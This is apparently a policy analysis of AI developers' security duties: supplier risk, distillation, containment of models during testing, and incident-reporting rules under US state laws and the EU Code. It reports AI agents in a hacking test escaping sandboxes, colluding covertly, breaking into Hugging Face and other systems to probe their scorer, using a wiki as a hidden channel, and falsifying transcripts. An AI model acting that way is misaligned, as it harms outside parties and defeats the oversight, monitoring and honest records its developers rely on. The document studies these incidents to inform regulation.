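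A workable duty would let the developer decide whether to publish, as current laws do for open weights. The law could require a company to identify the methods it has decided to keep secret and to protect them properly. A blanket rule covering "algorithmic insights" would be a mistake, because the term is broad enough to include most of what machine-learning researchers discuss at work.

### Contractors and business software

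Outside firms supply developers with contract workers, office software, open-source code and chips, and each can give an attacker a way in. Software is the easiest route. Experts in the RAND study rated attacks through open-source components as feasible for attackers at every level, while tampering with hardware takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group of users reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a third-party contractor. This happened on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the programme through which it offered the model to a limited set of users. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can end the access. But restricting a dangerous model to selected users achieves little if others can get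 in with a supplier's login.

In October, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, got into Anthropic's systems through business software. It was using AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, says that the agents found a way in in less than 12 hours, through commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, also attributes the access to third-party software.

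The two companies disagree about how serious this was.

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruders reached | Meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models | Limited parts of sales, personnel and IT systems, with some business contacts and basic account records, but no weights, AI system code or customer conversations |
| How well the defences worked | Ordinary business software was enough to endanger a leading developer | Attempts on Anthropic's own software failed for several days; monitoring flagged some activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |
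| What it means | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |
| Conduct of the test | Kept access to data to the absolute minimum | Cathedral broke some bounty rules and didn't disclose everything it had done |

Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version, because Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic has a reputation for caution to defend. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's invitation. He concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that connected outside applications are a problem for everyone, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

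Anthropic's strongest point is that the intruders could not reach the weights, which suggests that the company had separated them from its office systems. But the Slack messages discussed advanced models, and messages between researchers can contain algorithmic insights. Without knowing what the messages said, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the intruders saw a training method or only casual conversation.

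### What a supplier duty would require

A supplier-security duty would start with a list of every outside firm and program that can reach the developer's systems, and what each can reach. The developer would then limit each to the access its job needs. A contractor's permission to use an unreleased model should belong to a named person and expire with the task, and a sales tool shouldn't be able to open research channels. Contracts would require suppliers to meet minimum security standards, accept checks and report their own breaches quickly. The developer would also need a way to disconnect a supplier at once, as Anthropic did when it disabled the faulty software until the vendor confirmed a fix.

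For code, the duty could follow ISL3. The developer reviews outside components before using them and pins each one to a specific version, so that a malicious update isn't installed automatically.

Having fewer suppliers also helps. If a company connects 200 outside services, and each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an intruder through, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. With 50 services it is about 39 percent. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why a company can't rely on each supplier being fairly safe.

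New York's Department of Financial Services already requires banks and insurers to assess their suppliers, set minimum security practices for them and check them periodically. The department will also oversee the RAISE Act and could use these rules as a template.

The duty to check suppliers has limits, because a developer can question its suppliers but can rarely inspect its suppliers' suppliers, and no questionnaire will reveal a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about. Small vendors may also be unable to afford the checks, which would push developers towards a few large ones. A single flaw in a product that every frontier company uses would then expose all of them. Lawmakers could limit that effect by basing the strictness of the checks on what a supplier can access. A caterer, for example, would need a security audit only if its ordering system were connected to the company's calendar.

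### How distillation works

Distillation needs no intrusion at all. A company signs up as a customer of a stronger model, sends it a large number of prompts, records the answers and trains its own model, usually called the student, to imitate them. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, training tries to reduce

loss = −log *q*(*y₁* | *x*) − log *q*(*y₂* | *x*, *y₁*) − …

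where *q* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the stronger model's answer. The more likely the student is to produce the same answer, the lower the loss. After enough examples it often handles new prompts in a similar way too.

Buying a model's answers to train another model can be cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. A hundred million would cost $2 million, a small fraction of the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4. But the buyer gets less than someone who steals the weights. The new model learns only what the prompts drew out, and its developer still needs a decent model to start from, engineers and a lot of chips.

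The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute its success with relatively little computing power partly to new methods, including distillation from reasoning models. They also note that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for its final training run excluded the cost of earlier research, and that analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. So distillation may have saved DeepSeek some money and time, but the company still needed its own research and hardware.

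### The US advisory and the proposed duties

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The following month, CyberScoop reported on a bipartisan bill in Congress that would have NIST, the US standards agency, produce guidance on the problem. NIST's guidance is normally voluntary for private companies. This guidance could give smaller developers defences they would struggle to work out alone, but it wouldn't make distillation illegal or require anyone to prevent it.

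Other proposals go further and would have developers verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and share signs of distillation with one another. Without such checks, someone who wants a million answers can open 10,000 accounts and collect 100 from each, which looks like ordinary use. Opening that many accounts becomes slow and expensive if each one needs a verified identity and a real means of payment. If developers also share what they find, a payment card or network address that one of them has blocked won't work at the others.

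A determined company can get round customer checks by buying access through resellers or front companies. The checks would still make copying harder and catch careless operators. They would also burden honest customers who lack the right documents, such as students and small firms in countries where the developer can't easily verify identities.

### A common technique

The main reply is that distillation is an ordinary part of machine learning. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and the RAND study itself lists distillation among the standard ways to cut costs. Training on another company's outputs isn't generally illegal either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, but breaking those terms is usually a contract matter, and contracts are hard to enforce against a company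 in another country. Using fake identities or stolen payment details to get the outputs can be fraud, whatever the outputs are for.

Reuters reported in November 2026 (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during July talks with the United States. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits better with DeepSeek's spending on hardware, although US officials may have evidence they haven't published.

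Critics also worry about competition. A ban on learning from a model's outputs protects the companies that already have the best models, which they trained on enormous amounts of other people's writing. A legal duty to prevent distillation would turn a term in those companies' contracts into public policy, and could restrict a start-up or university laboratory that uses a commercial model to generate some training examples. If companies worked together to detect distillation, a few rivals would be exchanging information about customers and could, in effect, agree on whom to refuse. That risk would be lower if they shared only technical signs of abuse and each decided independently whom to refuse.

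Distillation is also where the argument for a mandatory duty is weakest. Much of the harm falls on the developer, which loses sales to a cheaper imitation and so has a strong reason to defend itself. Outsiders have more at stake when the student model acquires the stronger model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If the stronger model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, that refusal also keeps the explanation out of the student's training data. General programming skill is harder to withhold because customers pay for it, and it carries over to hacking. A duty confined to the most dangerous abilities would therefore be easier to justify than one covering every answer a developer sells.

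To detect distillation, developers have to examine customers' prompts, which can contain medical records, legal advice or unreleased code. Some businesses buy access only if the developer keeps none of this data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that Anthropic has introduced a system for such customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. The same approach could catch a single account that sends a large number of suspicious prompts. It would struggle more with 10,000 accounts sending a few each over several months, because linking them requires some record of each one's activity. Developers could keep limited records, such as payment details and the number and type of requests, and delete the text. They would miss some distillation that way, but avoiding lost sales is a poor reason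 to store every customer's conversations.

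## Containing models during testing and internal use

Until the summer of 2026, security duties for AI developers were almost entirely about preventing model theft. Then, in July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Better protection for the weights wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because the attack didn't involve stolen weights. Lawmakers began to discuss a second duty, to protect outsiders from the developer's own models. This is usually called containment, meaning technical limits that keep a model under test or in internal use from reaching outside systems.

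### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out many steps) attacks a target program and must retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof of success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test without many of its customer safeguards because it needed to measure the models' full capabilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol caused some.

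The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but still got onto the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, at Hugging Face they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, used someone's account at a company OpenAI doesn't name, and gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

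| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and going online without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage that the agents caused; OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
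| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI starts a full investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The alert that finally worked came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents online without permission. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion by itself and announced it three days before the alert. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems set off the alert, which might have come even later without it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. The 27 June warning is the hardest to excuse, because responders had traced the activity to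 the right test two weeks before the break-in.

Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, which helps explain why a model taking it would attack another company. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out the hidden text for their tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how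 they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then joined it, while others refused and left. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

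METR covered only the week of the attack, not OpenAI's response or planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where marked. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, the three investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate.

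OpenAI blames both its models' alignment, meaning how far they pursue what their developers intend, and its own precautions. It had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. It later found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

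### Later disclosures

By 30 July Anthropic had said that its models breached three companies during security tests, according to *Тести безпеки штучного інтелекту самовільно хакнули кілька авторитетних інтернет-ресурсів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Meta made a similar disclosure in early August, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes how a model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system. The testing firm Irregular had run both companies' tests, and mistakes in its set-up let the models reach the internet.

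*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 5 August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not foreseen what they would do with it. On 7 August TechCrunch reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got online through a leak in another testing firm's sandbox.

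*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 7 September that agents had used the site as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. By then it had notified dozens of outside parties about improper activity. *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes Reuters, which found that outside researchers rather than OpenAI had uncovered many of the cases, and that some had gone unnoticed for months.

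Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told TechCrunch that the incidents show test environments are not keeping up with the models. That describes OpenAI's case well, but in the Irregular and AI Security Institute cases, people had left a way out or deliberately opened one, and a much less capable model might have used it.

The frequency of such behaviour is hard to estimate. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs in one test, but the test used tasks that a model could solve only by escaping. The result therefore can't support Axios's suggestion that small percentages like this could add up to tens of thousands of incidents across all the runs that companies conduct. Still, the 198 unsolved tasks in ExploitGym show that developers sometimes set such tasks by accident.

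### Five containment duties

OpenAI's repair plan contains some version of each of the duties now under discussion. Most of them extend things that security teams already do.

| Duty | Ordinary practice | New with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate test systems | Running dangerous software in a sealed sandbox | The software searches for ways out, and many copies can cooperate |
| Limit internet access | Blocking every connection that isn't on an approved list | Deciding how much of the real internet a realistic test needs |
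| Monitor live | Alerts for strange logins and network traffic | Checking a model's reasoning and actions while it works |
| Name a person who can stop a run | An on-call incident leader | Authority over costly training and tests, with an automatic stop if nobody answers |
| Notify those harmed | Telling people when someone steals their data from you | Telling strangers that your model broke into their systems |

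Isolation is the oldest of the five. Technology firms have kept their sandboxes offline for a generation, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, so a law that only required a tested sandbox would have changed little. The company now says that cutting a test machine's direct connection to the internet isn't enough. It says every service the machine can reach needs the same protection, and at least two independent barriers should separate the model from the outside.

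A duty could require developers to show, before a risky run, that an attack from inside the sandbox fails. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked federal agencies to run their own tests of whether models can evade sandboxes (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

The duty should also cover more than hacking tests. OpenAI traced an early attempt to get around its internet block to 8 May, when an agent in training was working on a spreadsheet that linked to files it couldn't open. Models that employees use for everyday work raise the same problem. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say internal safeguards have often not been in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

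Limits on internet access are more controversial, because an offline test may underestimate what a model can do. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that testers need conditions as close as possible to a real attack, which for some models may mean controlled access to the internet. I think he is right to worry, because a developer that underestimates a model will also release it with weak safeguards. But the owners of the systems a model could reach online haven't agreed to take part. A sensible rule would keep tests offline by default and allow connections only to systems whose owners have consented, with someone monitoring throughout.

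OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, though the company has since had the chance to learn from the incident. Monitoring also needs records that the model can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

False alarms are the main ongoing burden of monitoring. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If a monitor watches 30,000 agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, staff must clear 300 false alarms, which takes 150 hours at half an hour each. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even 30 minutes is slow compared with the agents' pace in July, when they exchanged nearly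 300 messages and files in an average half-hour. OpenAI is therefore working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

On 27 June, people had seen the alert and let the run continue, so a better monitor wouldn't have fixed the problem. That is the reason to name someone who has the authority to stop a run and must account for the decision. All three alerts came on weekends, and the break-in began on a Saturday, so this person needs deputies at all hours. They also need protection from managers who might complain about an expensive false alarm. OpenAI is writing rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Some members of Congress are preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill to put a similar power into law.

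The last duty is to notify those affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but by then Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials itself. The owners of the German wiki waited much longer for any public account. OpenAI plans to coordinate notice to affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company with the most to lose from bad publicity. A law could set a deadline and require developers to tell victims which systems the model entered, what it took, and which passwords they need to change. Victims need this information whether or not the developer also has to report the event to the authorities.

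### EFF: known practices would have been enough

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sees these events as familiar security failures. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue in *EFF to Lawmakers* that longstanding practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face incident or reduced its harm. They want new legislation to address the immediate risks the incidents demonstrated and close gaps in existing law, so that companies can't take unreasonable risks with the public's security. In November, McKinney and Python (2026) added in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that most of the incidents had gone undetected until long afterwards because monitoring was inadequate. Their examples of breached sites include that of the Australian healthcare system.

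Much of the evidence supports EFF. OpenAI had a working monitor and didn't use it, and it restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. At least one of the flaws that the agents later used against OpenAI's own systems was already public. EFF had already been recommending this kind of basic maintenance before the incident became known. In June, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026) urged Congress to fund prompt updates and accurate inventories for government systems.

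EFF is less convincing when it suggests that basic precautions would have been enough everywhere. McKinney and Python describe companies testing AI on internet-connected systems, which fits the AI Security Institute's tests better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline, but they got past its controls by exploiting flaws nobody had known about. Security teams have long used layers of defence against unknown flaws, but few have had to contain 1,200 agents that share what they find. It is safer to say that basic precautions would have reduced the harm than that they would have prevented it.

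Legislating for demonstrated risks has a weakness too, because it works only if companies disclose their near misses. The first signs of this risk appeared in May, but only inside OpenAI, and lawmakers learned of them after Hugging Face had become a victim.

Some lawmakers doubt that they need new rules. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that, at a hearing on 2 December, subcommittee members suggested current law may already allow enforcement against such incidents. But the main US computer-crime law punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI intended this. A victim could sue for negligence, but would have to prove carelessness from records that the developer holds. An essay in Tech Policy Press instead proposes strict liability, as for blasting with dynamite, where the operator pays for the harm however careful it was. Victims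 would then not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to find out whose model had attacked them, so liability works much better alongside a duty of notice.

### OpenAI: a problem for the whole industry

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for both itself and the world. That fits its October proposal, which would put security duties on hosts, deployers and users as well as developers.

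The later disclosures support rules for the whole industry. Models from four developers escaped containment in tests by at least four organisations, so fixes at OpenAI alone would leave most of the problem in place. Testing firms and government institutes also need containment rules, because a developer cannot control a sandbox that someone else has set up. The case for containment duties on deployers and ordinary users is weaker, because the best-documented failures happened when specialists were using the models.

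OpenAI's emphasis on alignment is harder to turn into law. Better-behaved models would help, and the agents that refused to join the attack show that training can have some effect. But nobody can reliably certify that a model will behave, while an inspector can check whether a monitor was running or a connection was closed. As a partial substitute for certification, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to independent investigation of what caused the model's behavior, according to The Decoder. For now, the law should require barriers that hold even if the model misbehaves.

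### The coalition: evidence of catastrophic risk

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, gave a third reading in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They write that the summer's incidents and several whistleblower accounts should make it clear that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They want the government to set binding safety standards, with independent evaluation before a company deploys a model, even internally.

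The July incidents were not catastrophic. The agents copied data and credentials to get a higher test score, and there is no sign that they were trying to damage anything. Inferring a threat to human survival from these incidents requires assuming that future models will be far more capable, that they will pursue something worse than a high score, and that developers will fail to stop them. The incidents provide some evidence that developers will fail, but much less that models will pursue something worse.

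The coalition has a stronger case about serious harm short of extinction. Even with a harmless motive, the agents could have caused such harm if they had expected to find their clues on a hospital's network. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund signed the letter, draws attention to the agents' covert cooperation. This cooperation deserves more weight than EFF gives it, since hundreds of agents working together achieved things that none could have managed alone, and OpenAI's leaders hadn't grasped what was happening.

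People who think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction can still support binding standards, such as a law requiring developers to switch on monitoring during tests. OpenAI had the means to detect the attack but left them switched off for these tests, and Hugging Face, which had no say in that decision, had to deal with the break-in.

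## Reporting security incidents

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about the July break-in, but California's frontier AI law didn't require it to tell the state. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. An incident report is useful if somebody outside the company can act on it, for instance by warning other developers that use the same faulty software.

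### Noticing the incident

The state laws require developers to report the incidents they discover but impose little duty to look for them. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, and must follow that description. Smaller frontier developers don't have to do either. A company with poor logs will therefore have less to report than a careful one, and will look safer to anyone who judges by the number of reports.

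The EU's Code is stricter. Its rules on serious incidents, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, require signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for relevant information. Signatories must also tell users and other companies where to report an incident. They must start keeping records before an incident happens, because evidence is often scattered and a company may have overwritten it by the time it realises what happened.

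Fast detection matters much more than a short reporting deadline. If intruders go unnoticed for 14 months, as in the SolarWinds operation, the authorities would hear about the break-in only 12 days sooner under a 72-hour deadline than under a 15-day one, which shortens the total delay by less than 3 percent.

### Deciding whether it counts

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, an event can qualify in four ways:

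- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. This means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain things a model might do in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
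- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

So a theft of weights doesn't count by itself. It doesn't meet the billion-dollar test even if the stolen file is worth that much, because the damage has to come from something the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

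The injury condition means that developers will hardly ever have to report a theft, because a developer that knows about a theft probably won't hear about any resulting injury. The thief runs the model on machines where the developer keeps no logs, and police who investigate a death have little reason to ask which model the killer used.

Counting a theft as a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt also weakens the emergency rule. All three laws require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, the rule doesn't apply to a developer that learns a terrorist group has its weights and plans to use them tomorrow. The drafters can't have intended this gap. A court might read the rule more broadly, and any sensible company would call the police anyway.

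New York replaced its first definition of an incident with California's in the final version of its bill, though the first was better. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill that the legislature first passed covered theft, unauthorised access or "escape" of the weights, as well as a model acting on its own without a user's request, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The second category might well have covered the July break-in.

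Of the provisions in the state laws, the deception clause comes closest to covering near misses, since it doesn't require anyone to get hurt. It arguably applied to the July break-in, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that small alterations don't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgment first, and if it decides the clause doesn't apply, the state may never hear about the event.

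The reporting rules in all three states cover models that a company only uses internally. A model needs enough training compute to qualify as a frontier model, but it doesn't need to have customers, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

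### Theft under the EU's Code

Under the Code, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for infringements of fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among cybersecurity breaches. It defines this as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The definition doesn't require an injury.

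A signatory's lawyers could still argue that a theft which has harmed nobody isn't a serious incident and needn't be reported. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists the outcomes: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing ones.

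This is a weak argument for a signatory, because the five-day deadline for exfiltration would then apply to almost nothing. The Code also states that its measures should be read in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The argument is stronger for a developer that hasn't signed the Code and has to comply only with the Act.

The Code does little about near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories have to mention near misses only when they report an actual incident that seems connected to a pattern of them, which is too late to prevent that incident.

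| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights without injury | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, on the better reading |
| Near misses | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model | Only as part of a report on an incident |
| Internal models | Count | Count | Count | Count during development; less clear for models never meant for the EU market |
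| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Has facts that support a reasonable belief | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

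### When the clock starts

Companies usually learn about a break-in gradually. Suppose an incident has injured someone, so it is clearly reportable. The developer gets an alert on a Monday, has logs by Wednesday indicating that a reportable incident probably occurred, and confirms it three weeks after the alert. In Illinois, the 72 hours start on Wednesday, so the report is due on Saturday. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it confirmed it, and report about five weeks after the alert.

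Illinois's wording is better than California's because the deadline depends on the evidence, not on when managers are ready to reach a conclusion. New York's legislature added a separate trigger for when a company formally determines that an incident occurred. However, none of these laws specifies whose knowledge counts. On-call staff at OpenAI had a relevant alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, while its leaders still didn't understand what was happening. If the law counted what the security team knew, a company couldn't gain time by leaving its executives uninformed.

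The main objection to short deadlines is that early reports are often wrong. After three days a company may not know how the intruder got in or how much is missing, and the people who could find out are spending time on reports to regulators. The Code addresses this by having companies report in stages. The initial report covers the basic facts known so far, and the company can record what it doesn't know yet. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days after that.

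The states require so little in the first report that developers shouldn't have much trouble filing it quickly. The weakness is that a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, even though requiring one would add almost no work. A company could report on Thursday that it had lost one old checkpoint, discover on Friday that it had lost the finished model, and leave the first report as it was.

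### What the report contains and who reads it

California's and New York's forms have four fields: the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Illinois requires developers to report the first three, though its form also includes the fourth. A developer could comply without explaining how a thief got in, which is what other companies would most need to know.

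The Code asks for much more. The initial report must cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company must later provide a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

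Which agency receives a report affects what happens next. In California and Illinois, reports go to agencies that mostly prepare for disasters such as fires and floods. These agencies know how to coordinate a response, which would be valuable if a model caused an outage, but they aren't the obvious choice for pursuing a foreign intelligence service. In New York, reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which has years of experience with security breaches at banks. All three states may pass reports to the federal government, but none has to.

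The authorities have to review the developers' reports, but the laws don't require them to investigate, reply or warn anyone. Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states, so a victim such as Hugging Face could report one even if the developer didn't. The authorities may review reports from the public but don't have to.

The AI Office is short of staff, which may limit its ability to use detailed incident reports. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that its staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to look ahead.

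### A theft discovered on 1 March 2027

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The developer knows of no injury. The model is above every compute threshold, people use it in all three states and in the EU, and the developer has signed the Code. The New York and Illinois laws will have applied since 1 January, according to Pozza and colleagues and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

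| Regime | Is a report due? | To whom and by when? | If the developer already knew that the theft had led to an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Nobody | Office of Emergency Services, by Tuesday 16 March |
| New York | No | Nobody | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by 09:00 on Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois | No | Nobody | Emergency management agency and attorney general, by 09:00 on Thursday 4 March |
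| EU Code | Yes | AI Office and any applicable national authorities, by Saturday 6 March | The same deadline for the theft |

EU law generally moves a deadline that falls on a Saturday to the next working day, which here is Monday 8 March. That rule may not apply to a voluntary code, so a careful company would file by Saturday. An update would then be due by 3 April.

A company could have to keep reporting on an incident for a long time. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm "if possible" and has taken steps to assess and mitigate the related risks. Nobody can retrieve copied weights, so the company and the AI Office may disagree about when such an incident is resolved.

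Now suppose that the developer learns at 09:00 on Monday 12 April that criminals used the stolen model in an attack on a hospital, and that a patient was injured. The theft is now reportable in all three states. The developer must report it to New York and Illinois, which have the shortest deadlines of any state, by 09:00 on Thursday 15 April, 45 days after discovering the theft. It must report to California by Tuesday 27 April. A warning in March might have prevented the injury.

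The answers for the states would be the same if the developer had used the model only internally. In Europe the developer would have more room to argue, because the AI Act is mainly about models that companies place on the EU market, even though the Code covers a model's whole life, including its development.

### Confidentiality and public warning

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The exemption is justified because a report may describe a flaw that the company hasn't fixed, and a collection of such reports would be worth stealing. California and Illinois tell their agencies to take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports about the internal use of models, but give no equally explicit instruction for reports of incidents involving commercial models.

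Keeping incident reports secret deprives others of a warning they could have used. If a thief got in through a flaw in widely used software, every other developer using that software is exposed until somebody tells them. The state laws allow officials to share reports with other parts of government but don't set up any channel for sharing them with other developers, the victims or the public.

The public will get only anonymized yearly summaries. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by the start of 2029. With so few frontier developers, a detailed summary of a single theft would probably identify the company, so officials will be tempted to make it vague.

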